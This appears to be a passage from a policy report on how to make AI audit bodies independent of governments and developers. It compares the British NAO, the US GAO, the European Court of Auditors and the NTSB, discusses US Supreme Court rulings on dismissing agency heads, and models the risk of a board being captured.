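IDI also investigates acute threats to auditors' independence. It opened 18 such cases between 2018 and 2025, half of them in INTOSAI's European region. IDI can act only after somebody brings it a case, so the count can't show where threats are most common. But it does suggest that they also occur outside poor countries with weak institutions.

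Better laws would remove only part of the pressure on audit institutions. OECD/IDI asked 50 of them what interfered with their independence, and 43% of the answers concerned informal factors such as unwritten expectations and political relationships. Informal factors also made up 58% of the answers about what strengthened independence. Several heads of audit institutions told interviewers that the people who had appointed them then expected loyalty, without saying so openly. The chance of reappointment adds to this pressure by giving the head a reason to please whoever controls the decision. Vague grounds for dismissal also weaken independence, because a politician can threaten to use them without having to prove a case.

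Boards are also vulnerable if all their members' terms end together, because political parties can then share out the seats in one round of bargaining. The European Court of Auditors has 27 members who serve six-year terms. Its first members received terms of different lengths so that later terms would not all expire at once.

An open appointment process can help a new head resist pressure. In Paraguay, the Senate publicly proposes a shortlist for the post of comptroller general, and the Chamber of Deputies elects one candidate in a recorded vote on live television. In Jordan, people whom OECD/IDI consulted trusted the head of the Audit Bureau partly because he came from a university and not from party politics. No rule requires such a background, so that trust could be lost with the next appointment.

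OECD/IDI names countries mostly to illustrate good practice and leaves most accounts of interference anonymous. This protects the people who gave the accounts, but it means outsiders can't check the accounts. They are consistent across countries and kinds of audit institution, which makes them somewhat more credible.

The report warns that attempts to weaken an auditor's independence often begin with attacks on its credibility. AI auditors would be especially easy to attack this way, because their methods are new and the developer can usually claim to know its model better than they do.

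### Who can dismiss the head of a US agency?

Security of tenure is very hard to provide in the United States. The Supreme Court reads the Constitution as giving the president the power to dismiss officials, so Congress can't limit that power simply by passing a law.

In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the US Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving a cause, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission exercised no executive power because it investigated and reported for Congress, advised the courts,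 and handled competition cases in a partly legislative and partly judicial way. Dozens of agencies came to have similar protection.

The Court later narrowed this exception. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the private auditors of listed companies and is an obvious precedent for an "auditor of auditors" in AI. The Court rejected the two layers of protection from the president that Congress had given the board. In *Seila Law* (2020), it struck down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau director's protection from dismissal because the director led the agency alone. It did the same for another agency in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), although Ballotpedia notes that neither ruling fully overturned *Humphrey's Executor*. For about six years, Congress could protect the members of some expert boards from dismissal but not the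 single head of an agency, which gave anyone designing a federal AI body a strong legal reason to prefer a board.

That reason disappeared on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held, six to three, that the FTC's protection was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to dismiss at will the officials who exercise it for him. It considered the FTC's powers to issue binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue them in federal court all executive.

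The majority also argued that independent agencies are never really free of politics, because an agency that no longer answers to the president tends to answer to Congress instead, and that voters can't tell whom to blame when such an agency fails. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). As policy, the majority's argument is weaker for an audit body than for a regulator. If a finding embarrasses the president, an auditor accountable to him answers to an interested party. But the ruling rests on the text and history of the Constitution, so this policy objection would not change the result.

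On the same day, the Court announced its only exception so far. President Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation of mortgage fraud. According to *Trump v. Cook* (2026), she was the first governor any president had dismissed in the central bank's 111-year history. By five votes to four, the Court upheld the law that lets the president dismiss governors only "for cause" and let Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal. It has not yet decided whether the president had sufficient cause.

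According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor of two early national banks, which the founding generation had kept free of political control. The majority also held that a governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the distinction between the cases depends on two votes.

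Countries that can still protect their auditors from dismissal would leave less room for dispute by listing the grounds in law. In *Cook*, the statute never defined "cause". The government argued that it covered any concern the president might have about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. The Court found that too lenient, but it also rejected Cook's narrower definition and did not supply a full one of its own.

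### What protection could a new federal AI body still have?

If a new federal AI body made rules, decided cases or sued companies, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will, whether it had a single head or a board. A fixed term would not prevent this, because it only limits how long they can serve.

The exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to cover an AI audit body. The Congressional Research Service expects the Court to look for founding-era precedents when it considers other agencies, and nothing from that period resembles an AI regulator. The closest equivalent to a national auditor then was the Comptroller of the Treasury. James Madison proposed that the comptroller serve for a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President", which the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Slaughter*.

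Congress would have a better chance of protecting a body that only investigates and reports. The majority in *Slaughter* accepted that Congress may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited an earlier decision under which "investigative and informative" powers may count as such help. But elsewhere in the opinion it described investigative powers as "quintessentially executive".

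The difference probably depends on whom the investigation serves. An office that studies frontier models so that Congress can write better laws serves Congress. An office that inspects a developer to see whether it obeys a safety law looks much more like part of the executive, because the majority said that an agency uses executive power when it executes a congressional mandate against private parties. Most people mean this second kind of work when they talk about AI audits. Under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress could not enforce the law through an officer of its own either.

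The Court also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. If it may, an AI audit body organised as a court might benefit. Nor did the Court settle the position of "inferior officers", who work under a senior official appointed by the president. Earlier rulings let Congress protect some of these officers if their duties were limited. The head of an AI audit office inside a department might therefore have some protection, but the department's secretary would supervise the office and could influence it without dismissing anyone.

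Even when one person heads an agency, Congress can require the Senate's consent to the appointment and prescribe how the office does its work. With a board, Congress could also require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote before the agency acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. On a board balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule prevents the president's party from acting alone.

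Quorum rules suit a regulator better than an auditor. They are meant to stop an agency from acting too freely, but the main danger for an audit body is that it won't publish its findings. A president who wanted to suppress a report could dismiss enough members to leave the board without a quorum. Congress might do better to have completed findings become public on a fixed date unless a supermajority of the board votes to delay them. Dismissing members would then make it harder to hold a report back. No court has ruled on such a scheme, but the Supreme Court has so far accepted general procedural rules for agencies.

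To take control of a board, a president also has to dismiss and replace more people, usually in public and with the Senate's consent for the replacements. That may deter a president who cares about the political cost, but it did not prevent the dismissal of FTC commissioners Slaughter and Bedoya.

### A checklist for both kinds of independence

The eight headings of the Mexico Declaration can cover independence from companies as well as from ministers.

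| | Independence from ministers | Independence from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Only the legislature can close or merge the body | Its authority does not depend on an agreement with a developer |
| Tenure | The head or members serve long, fixed terms, and the law lists the grounds for dismissal | Companies have no say in appointments, and office-holders are immune from lawsuits over their normal duties |
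| Mandate | Ministers may request an audit but cannot order or forbid one | A developer cannot refuse an audit, choose the auditor or limit which models it covers |
| Access | Government agencies must share relevant information, including classified test results | The law gives access to models, records and staff, with penalties for refusal |
| Reporting | The body must report to the legislature without going through a ministry | No confidentiality agreement overrides the duty to report |
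| Content and timing | Ministers do not approve drafts or choose publication dates | A company may correct errors and request cuts, but the body decides |
| Follow-up | Government must answer findings about its own conduct | The developer must publish a plan with deadlines, and the body checks the fixes |
| Money and staff | The legislature sets the budget, and the body hires its own staff | No payment depends on a finding, and rules limit moves between the body and the companies |

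An audit body can be independent of government and still depend on the developers it audits. For example, the head of an AI audit office could have the same tenure as New Zealand's Auditor-General and report directly to parliament, while the office obtained its models by voluntary agreement, as AISI does. No minister could dismiss the head for an unwelcome finding, but a developer could prevent the finding by withholding the model.

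The EU's AI Office has powers that leave developers few legal ways to keep it out, but the Commission's leaders can set its priorities. CAISSI has neither a legal right of access nor protection from ministers.

In the United States, giving a federal body more power over AI companies can now make it less independent, because the more power it has, the more clearly that power is executive and the more freely the president can dismiss whoever holds it. Congress could have a regulator under the president collect the companies' records, and have an office better protected from dismissal report to Congress on how the regulator uses them. That office could criticise the regulator more freely, but unless it had its own right of access, it would see only what the regulator had chosen to collect.

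## How does an audit office under a single head work?

In an audit office under a single head, one person has the final say on every finding, whoever did the work. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General leads the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments for Parliament. The US Comptroller General leads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does similar work for Congress. Both heads have far more legal protection than the directors of today's AI institutes, but both offices have still had problems.

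### The British office, from appointment to signature

The monarch appoints the Comptroller and Auditor General at the request of the House of Commons. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the prime minister proposes the appointment but needs the agreement of the MP who chairs the Committee of Public Accounts, which questions officials about the auditor's reports. By convention that MP comes from an opposition party. The government therefore can't choose its auditor alone, as HM Treasury points out in the Act's explanatory notes.

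The auditor serves a single ten-year term and so doesn't need to seek reappointment. Removal takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament. The Act lists no grounds for removal, so what protects the auditor is the number of people who would have to agree to it. The prime minister and the committee chair settle the auditor's pay in advance, and none of it may depend on performance. For two years after leaving, a former auditor can't work for the Crown or for any organisation that the office audits.

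The NAO and its head take their yearly budget estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a separate group of MPs that oversees the office. The Commission can change the estimate before it goes to the Commons, while the Treasury can only advise.

The head has "complete discretion" over what to examine and how. The Committee of Public Accounts can propose topics, which the head must consider but may decline. For example, the head accepted a request from the committee's chair for a report on government compensation schemes.

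Before publishing a report, the office checks its facts with the organisation it has audited. National Audit Office (2024), a reply to a freedom of information request, describes sending one draft to the organisation's finance director and a later one to its accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending. Both may comment on factual accuracy. If the two sides agree on the facts, a later parliamentary hearing can concentrate on what went wrong instead of whose figures are right.

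The audited organisation cannot veto the office's reports. The office once published a report on defence spending before it had the Ministry of Defence's final letter agreeing the text. According to Accountancy Age's *NAO slammed for failing to check report with MOD*, a spokesman said the auditors had accepted amendments until the evening before, when time ran out. He called publication without agreement "unusual but not unprecedented".

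The head decides what each report concludes. The National Audit Office certified 406 sets of accounts and published 62 value-for-money reports and similar pieces of work in one year, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2022-23* (2023). No one could check all of that personally, so the head delegates work to staff under a scheme that the Public Accounts Commission approves. Once Parliament has received a report, parliamentary privilege protects the head from legal challenge over it.

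### The American office

Under US law, a commission of ten senior members of Congress, from both parties and both chambers, recommends to the president at least three candidates for comptroller general. The president nominates one person, and the Senate votes on the nomination. The comptroller general's term is 15 years.

Congress, not the president, can dismiss the comptroller general, either by impeachment or by a joint resolution for causes such as neglect of duty. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* cites a budget expert who therefore expects that a party holding the presidency and both chambers could remove a comptroller general mid-term.

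GAO requests funding from Congress each year. For 2027 it requested $860 million, 5.9% more than the year before, but still planned to cut its staff by 4.2%, to 3,210, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Pledges Fraud Battle, Tech Advances With Higher 2027 Budget*. GAO carries out audits requested by Congress and those required by laws and committee reports, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. The head of the British audit office has more freedom than GAO's head to begin an audit that no politician has requested.

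The director in charge of an audit signs most GAO reports, but the comptroller general answers to Congress for all of them. GAO sends its drafts to the audited agency, normally allows up to 30 days for comments, and prints the agency's written comments in the final report, so readers can usually see where the agency disagrees. The British procedure tries to settle factual disputes before anyone outside sees the report.

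### Why Britain added a board in 2011

Until the 2011 Act, the British head had no fixed term and no board. In law, the NAO consisted of the head and the staff the head appointed. The change followed press coverage of the expenses of Sir John Bourn, who held the post from 1988 to 2008. He was responsible for telling departments whether they had spent public money well, and the coverage concerned his first-class travel and stays in five-star hotels. Accountancy Age's *Behind the numbers* (2009) describes how the controversy damaged the whole office's reputation, although it did not concern the office's audits.

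In July 2007 the Public Accounts Commission put the head's expenses under independent oversight. It then asked John Tiner, a former chief executive of Britain's financial regulator, to review how the office was run. Parliament wanted someone to supervise the head, whose value depended on being free from supervision. Tiner's *Review of the National Audit Office's Corporate Governance* (2008) proposed a board to oversee the organisation, with the head keeping "complete personal discretion" over audit judgements. The Commission largely agreed, and concluded in UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Fifteenth Report* that the old arrangements had given up ordinary checks and balances to protect independent judgement.

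The board has nine members: the head, three employees and five outsiders, one of whom chairs it. The board and the head agree a strategy. The board monitors the head's work and can offer advice, which the head must consider but need not follow. No board member can order the head to change a finding. National Audit Office (2022), a code of practice on the relationship, also bars the outside members from commenting publicly on audit judgements. If the board and the head have a dispute, a senior outside member tries to mediate, and either side can then ask for the Commission's views.

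The board has no vote on findings, for good reason. Most outside members serve for up to three years and can then seek one more term from the Commission, so they have less protection than the head. A vote would have let members who might want reappointment help decide whether a critical report was fair.

David Heald, an expert on public sector accounting, objected to the reform at the time. He argued in *A reform too far* that none of it would have happened without the press criticism of Bourn. He may well have been right about the cause, but the lack of checks was a weakness whatever drew attention to it.

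The board also helps when the head has a conflict of interest. Amyas Morse, a later Comptroller and Auditor General, had been an official at the Ministry of Defence, so he stayed out of the defence report that went ahead without the ministry's letter. A senior colleague ran the work, and the board's chair, Sir Andrew Likierman, oversaw it. An AI audit office would probably need such substitutes more often, because many people qualified to lead it will have worked for a frontier company.

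### Pressure on one person

Supporters of the single-head form argue that one person can decide quickly, that everyone knows whom to hold responsible, and that the office states a single position. The defence report is weak evidence of speed. The auditors could accept corrections until the last evening without gathering votes on each change, but a well-run board might have met the same deadline.

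A single head who is clearly responsible for a decision can also come under pressure over it, as Gene Dodaro, the comptroller general until December 2025, did in his last year. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved, and the comptroller general can sue to have the money released. GAO repeatedly found that the Trump administration's budget office had broken this law. *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025) reports that pressure on Dodaro to sue intensified after the Supreme Court suggested in the autumn of 2025 that perhaps only the comptroller general could do so.

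GAO also faced pressure from the White House budget office. Its director, Russell Vought, had said that GAO "shouldn't exist". Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’ as Dems hammer*.

Dodaro finished his term without suing, and GAO kept issuing findings against the administration. His legal protection from removal seems to have worked, because a president at odds with him had to wait for his term to end. But that protection can't make an agency hand over its records. The episode also shows how hard it is to judge a single decision-maker from outside. Dodaro may have had sound legal reasons not to sue, or he may have wanted to spare GAO a bigger fight. A board would at least have had to discuss whether to sue, and might have recorded a vote.

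### The vacancy after December 2025

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025. The law requires the comptroller general to name an acting successor, and Orice Williams Brown, who had worked at GAO for more than 30 years, took over the next day.

GAO's routine work continued during the vacancy. In November 2026 it reported that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit that proved unsuitable for its planned detention centre. Under Brown, GAO also kept issuing findings about withheld money. It hadn't sued over the money by mid-November, but it hadn't under Dodaro either, so the vacancy may not be the reason.

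Long vacancies are normal at GAO. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the government ethics campaign group CREW, notes that acting heads served for at least two years in each of the last two vacancies. Under British law, the board can authorise an employee to do the head's job during a vacancy, with the Public Accounts Commission's agreement, but that authority expires after six months. The deadline puts pressure on politicians to agree on a successor, but if they miss it, nobody can exercise the head's powers, which could be worse than having an acting head.

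The choice of Dodaro's successor has probably done more harm than the vacancy. In 2010 a bipartisan search took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed Dodaro without opposition. This time the ten-member commission never met. On 16 November 2026, after the Republicans had lost control of the next Senate, the White House nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy to Vought at the budget office. If the Senate confirms him, he will take charge of investigations into decisions by the administration he now serves.

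Two former comptrollers general, Dodaro and David Walker, objected that the law requires the commission to send the president a list. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit. Ueland told senators that he wouldn't be anyone's "stooge". He also said he had avoided reading GAO's findings against his own office so as not to prejudge them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (2026).

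On 30 November, 540 former GAO employees wrote to the Senate committee considering Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO. They argued that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", as FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports. The next day the committee approved Ueland 8–7 along party lines. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, is keeping the nomination out of a group vote on the Senate floor, according to Heckman (2026) in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*.

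The loss of credibility is a prediction, and the former employees making it are loyal to their old office. But their argument applies even if Ueland turns out to be fair, because readers who can't check an audit themselves rely partly on the reputation of the person responsible, and a single-head office has only one such person. The 15-year term would protect Ueland from a future president's anger, but it could also keep him in office until late 2041 if he proved to be a poor choice.

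The British appointment rule would be harder to bypass. A prime minister who ignored the opposition's committee chair could not lawfully propose anyone, whereas the president could nominate someone to the Senate even if the American commission did nothing. A law setting up an AI audit office could require the bipartisan list before any nomination is valid and set a deadline for producing it.

### The disputed release under a single head

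Take the company that plans to release a frontier model in two weeks, and suppose that an AI audit office on British lines has found that the model gives serious help with cyberattacks. The usual clearance of drafts would take far too long, so the office would need something like this timetable:

| Days before release | The audit office | The company |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Sends the company a draft and its test records | Checks the facts |
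| 11 | Considers the reply | Lists errors and hands over the final filters |
| 10 to 6 | Repeats the main tests with the filters on | Can object to how the auditors installed them |
| 5 | The head hears both sides and decides | Submits a written objection |
| 4 | Publishes the finding with the objection attached | Decides whether to go ahead |

The repeat test could largely settle the company's complaint about the missing filters. The company can supply evidence on whether the test networks were too easy to break into, but the head has to judge how much the difference matters. The complaint that rival models already give as much help is about whether to allow the release, not whether the finding is correct. That decision is for a regulator or a minister, since an audit office like the NAO can't stop a release.

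The company could also go to court. The NAO thinks it is unclear whether parliamentary privilege covers its drafts, so an AI office with the same protection would be most open to legal challenge during these ten days. A court order that delayed publication by a fortnight would help the company almost as much as a favourable finding. The law creating the office should therefore protect drafts as well as published reports.

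The minister, who wants the release to go ahead, can telephone the head and argue. Under the British rules, the minister can't order the head to change the finding or dismiss the head for refusing. The head may still give way, and could do so without lying by asking for another round of tests. The request would sound responsible, but the tests would not finish until after the release.

The National Audit Office (NAO) keeps its drafts confidential, so outsiders couldn't compare what the auditors first found with what the head published, and might never learn of a difference. In 2024 it refused to release the drafts of its report on compensation schemes, on the sound grounds that unfinished work can mislead and that organisations would share less if drafts became public. The board couldn't issue the auditors' finding itself, and its outside members couldn't comment publicly on the head's judgement.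 Staff could complain to the board's senior independent member, who hears from whistleblowers under the NAO's *Terms of Reference* (2024). That member could raise the matter with the Commission, though probably after the model was in use.

One remedy is to have the audit team file its conclusion before the head decides. If the head reached a different conclusion, or postponed the decision past the release date, the office would have to publish both views and the head's reasons within, say, 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The head could still overrule the team, as a head sometimes should, but not in private. However, companies would have more reason to lobby the audit team.

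### What an AI audit office could copy

When releases are weeks apart, the most useful feature of the single-head form is that the head can publish without the company's agreement, after setting a deadline for comments and accepting the corrections that arrive in time. The freedom to choose audits, as in Britain, also suits AI better than GAO's reliance on requests, because a company may announce and release a model before any committee has met. GAO's practice of printing objections would also work well, because the auditors would not have to negotiate an agreed text with a company that gains from delay.

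GAO usually allows 30 days for comments, which is longer than many release schedules permit, and an AI office could probably allow no more than three to five days. Yearly budgets are also awkward, because the office may suddenly need a lot of computing power to test an unexpected model. The head of the British audit office can move money between budget lines during the year, but needs a supplementary estimate to spend more than Parliament has approved. An AI office would need a reserve that it could spend without further approval.

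An acting head would matter more in auditing AI than in auditing public accounts. A finding about a poorly handled warehouse purchase is still useful six months late, but developers could release several major AI systems during six months in which nobody can sign findings. The law could require a deputy, approved in the same way as the head, who takes over at once with full powers.

The British rules on later employment also need rewriting. They stop a former auditor from working for the government or the organisations that the office audits, because those employers might reward leniency. For an AI office, the rules would have to cover frontier developers, their main investors and the cloud companies that supply them.

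The limits of one person's knowledge are harder to fix. A head who understands software security well enough to overrule the team on a hacking test may know very little about biology, and would then have to accept whatever the specialists said about how much a model helps with making a pathogen. The head would also have little guidance when the specialists disagreed, because standards for auditing AI are less settled than those for accounting.

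## How does a board that decides jointly work?

The members of an audit board decide each finding together, usually by majority vote. They gather evidence much as an auditor general's staff would, but unlike a court, they cannot pass judgment on anyone. The chair often acts as auditor general in practice, as Elm-Larsen points out in *A Critical Investigation of SAIs' Organisation and Function* (2022), so the other members matter most when they disagree with the chair.

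A board that decides jointly can help protect an AI audit body from pressure, because a developer or a minister would have to win over several people instead of one. How much it helps depends on who chooses the members, how long they serve and whether they all stay.

### The European Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors checks how the European Union raises and spends its money. Although it is called a court, it is a board and can't try or punish anybody. It has one member from each of the 27 member states. Each government recommends a person for its own seat, and the Council, where the governments meet, appoints that member by qualified majority after consulting the European Parliament. According to the European Parliament's *Fact Sheets on the European Union* (2024), members serve renewable six-year terms and have the same immunities as judges of the EU's Court of Justice.

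The Parliament can object to a candidate but can't block one. It has complained that disagreements with the Council over some appointments could harm the Court's relations with both institutions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. Reappointment is probably a bigger weakness, because a member who wants a second term needs a recommendation from their home government, which spends some of the money the Court audits.

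Twenty-seven people can't draft a report together, so the Court works through five chambers of at least five members each. The European Court of Auditors' *Rules of Procedure of the Court of Auditors of the European Union* (2020) set out how a typical report becomes final:

1. The chamber appoints a "reporting member", who leads the audit and submits a draft.
2. The chamber votes. The report needs a majority of all the chamber's members, including any who are absent, and the chamber's elected dean breaks a tie.
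3. The dean sends the adopted report to every member of the Court.
4. The report becomes final after five working days, unless enough members ask for the whole Court to decide.

The whole European Court of Auditors adopts the annual report on the EU budget. Adoption requires the votes of 14 of the 27 members, and at least 18 must be present for the Court to deliberate.

The European Court of Auditors meets in private unless it decides otherwise, and its Rules of Procedure do not provide for publishing dissents. Its *Rules for Implementing the Rules of Procedure of the Court of Auditors* (2021) allow members to comment in public on what the Court has published, but require them to keep confidential what they know as members. Readers therefore get one clear position and can't tell whether the members agreed on it easily or by a single vote.

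Ministers can't dismiss a member. If colleagues suspect a serious breach of duty, the member can answer in writing and in person. The members then vote in secret, and four fifths of them must agree to send the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. The members brought such a case against a former colleague, Karel Pinxten, and in 2021 the Court of Justice took away two thirds of his pension.

### Germany and Japan

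Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, has 61 members with the status and legal protection of judges, but very few of them decide any one matter. Elm-Larsen describes a Grand Senate that decides strategy and the contents of the annual report, while smaller senates, audit groups and colleges of two or three members take the other decisions. In a college of two, each member has a veto until someone else steps in.

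The two chambers of the German parliament elect the president and vice-president of the Federal Court of Audit for a single twelve-year term, on the government's proposal. According to Elm-Larsen, the president alone has authority over performance audits, which examine whether public bodies use money well. If so, the court's board decides jointly on only some of its work.

Japan's Board of Audit has three commissioners. Under the Board of Audit Act, the cabinet appoints them for fixed terms with the consent of both houses of parliament, and two votes are enough for a decision. A commissioner can be removed for a breach of duty only if the other two find that a breach occurred and both houses then vote for removal.

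An AI board could copy the chambers, for example with one for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons. Specialists would then decide the matters they understand best. But only three votes would protect a finding made by a chamber of three, however many members the board has.

### How much do extra votes help?

Suppose that a finding is either right or wrong, and that each member independently judges it correctly with probability 0.7. A single head is then right 70% of the time. A board of five is right whenever at least three members are:

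- **Exactly three right:** there are ten ways to pick the three, so the probability is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309.
- **Exactly four right:** there are five ways to pick the four, so it is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360.
- **All five right:** 0.7⁵ = 0.168.

These add up to 0.837, so the board is right 83.7% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

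The same method gives the chance that a company captures a majority of the board. Suppose the company has a 20% chance of capturing each member, again independently. On a board of three, the chance of capturing exactly two members is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096 and the chance of capturing all three is 0.2³ = 0.008, for a total of 10.4%. On a board of five, the chances of capturing exactly three, four and five members are 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512, 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064 and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003, for a total of 5.8%.

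| | One head | Three members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct finding, if each member is right 70% of the time | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| Captured majority, if the chance for each member is 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Captured majority, if the chance for each member is 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

The gains depend on the members deciding independently. If one minister picks all five members, or if all five spent their careers at the same two or three companies, whatever sways one of them will probably sway the others. In the extreme case, the company captures either everybody or nobody, and the risk is 20% however many members there are. For an intermediate case, suppose the members are equally likely to all go the same way or to decide independently. The risk is then half of 20% plus half of 5.8%, or 12.9%, which is higher than for a board of three independent members.

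If the chance of capturing each member exceeds one half, a majority of the board is more likely to be captured than a single head, as the last row of the table shows. The chance could be that high in a country where nearly everyone qualified to sit on the board has worked for a frontier developer or hopes to.

Treating error and capture separately also overstates the advantage of boards, because mistaken votes and captured votes both count toward the wrong finding. Suppose that a model is dangerous, that each member has a 20% chance of being captured, that captured members always vote for the company, and that the others recognise the danger 70% of the time. Each member then votes correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A single head gets the finding right 56% of the time and a board of five 61.1%, an advantage of only about five percentage points. If the chance of capture rises above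 roughly 29%, each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, and the single head does better.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI auditors, so a government can't use the figures to decide how large a board should be. The figures do suggest that it would gain more by varying who appoints the members and where they come from than by adding seats.

### Groups in the laboratory

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (2005), the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested whether groups make better decisions than individuals. Their subjects, Princeton students, made decisions alone and in groups of five.

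In one experiment, the students watched a computer draw balls from an urn that began half red and half blue. At some unannounced point, the mixture changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. The students had to say which colour had become more common, and they lost points for waiting. In the other experiment, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and had to respond to a change in government spending partly hidden by random fluctuations.

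In both experiments the groups scored a few per cent better than individuals on average and needed no more evidence before acting. Requiring a unanimous decision rather than a majority made no significant difference. In a later study with groups of four and eight, Blinder and Morgan found that the larger groups did only very slightly better and that appointing a leader did not help.

These results are encouraging for boards, but the experiments tested groups under easier conditions than an audit board would face. The students all wanted the right answer, saw the same evidence and were under no pressure from a company or minister. Blinder and Morgan also measured delay by the number of draws or simulated periods before a decision, not by elapsed time. A board that needs no more evidence may still take a week to find a date when everyone can meet.

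### Staggered terms

Staggered terms prevent any government from filling a whole board at once. On 18 October 1977, the Council appointed the first nine members of the European Court of Auditors. Four, chosen by lot, received four-year terms, and the other five received the normal six (CVCE, *Composition of the European Court of Auditors*).

The effect was still visible in 2016, when only ten of the Court's 28 members reached the end of their terms. Nine terms ended on 6 May and one on 1 November, according to the Council of the EU's *Partial renewal of the members of the Court of Auditors* (2015).

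The US Congress did something similar for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at nuclear weapons sites. Under the U.S. Code, its first five members received terms of one, two, three, four and five years, so that one term would expire each year.

This pattern may still replace the members of an AI board too quickly. A president or government in office for four years would fill four of the five seats, enough that the members' votes would no longer be independent of each other. With ten-year terms and one vacancy every two years, the same government would normally fill two. But long, staggered terms only work if members can serve them out, and many board members in the United States now can't.

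### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. It resembles an AI auditor more closely than the three audit offices do, because it examines private companies such as airlines and aircraft makers. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, which regulators and companies can adopt or refuse.

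The board began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it independent from April 1975. The department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. If the FAA had missed something that contributed to a crash, investigators in the same department would have had to criticise colleagues, and perhaps their own minister. An AI regulator that has approved a company's safeguards will have the same reason to play down a failure. A separate investigating board could find that the regulator had made a mistake.

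The NTSB is not completely separate from the FAA, since it also hears appeals against the FAA's enforcement decisions. But the board does not depend on the FAA for evidence, because it can subpoena documents and testimony and sue in federal court if a company refuses.

Under the U.S. Code's *General organization* section on the NTSB, the president appoints the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. At most three may belong to one party, and at least three must have relevant technical or professional expertise. Three members make a quorum. The board must vote in public. Members may meet privately only if they take no vote and a member of each party represented on the board is present, and they must later publish a summary of the discussion. Unlike the European auditors, NTSB members who disagree with a report can attach a written dissent.

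The law also limits dismissal to the same three grounds that once protected FTC commissioners. In May 2025 the White House dismissed Alvin Brown, the Democratic vice chair, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Experts couldn't remember a similar dismissal from the board, according to AP's *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The White House later attributed the dismissal to his performance. Brown sued, arguing that it was unlawful and racially discriminatory. While his case continued, the Senate confirmed John DeLeeuw to Brown's seat, according to Reuters' *Todd Inman* (2026).

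On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case. She accepted that the president had broken the statute, but held that its protection against removal was no longer valid after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the board's members exercise executive power. She also found that Brown had not adequately alleged discrimination. The fullest account is *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), published by RedState, a conservative website. *NTSB Defeats Ex-Member's Race Bias Suit Over Removal* (Hoff, 2026), published by the legal news service Law360, confirms the outcome and that the judge relied on the Supreme Court's ruling.

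Friedrich counted accident investigation among the NTSB's executive functions, so her decision counts against trying to protect an American AI board by modelling it on the NTSB. She also cited the NTSB's power to issue binding regulations, so a body that only investigates, and does so for Congress, might still get a different ruling.

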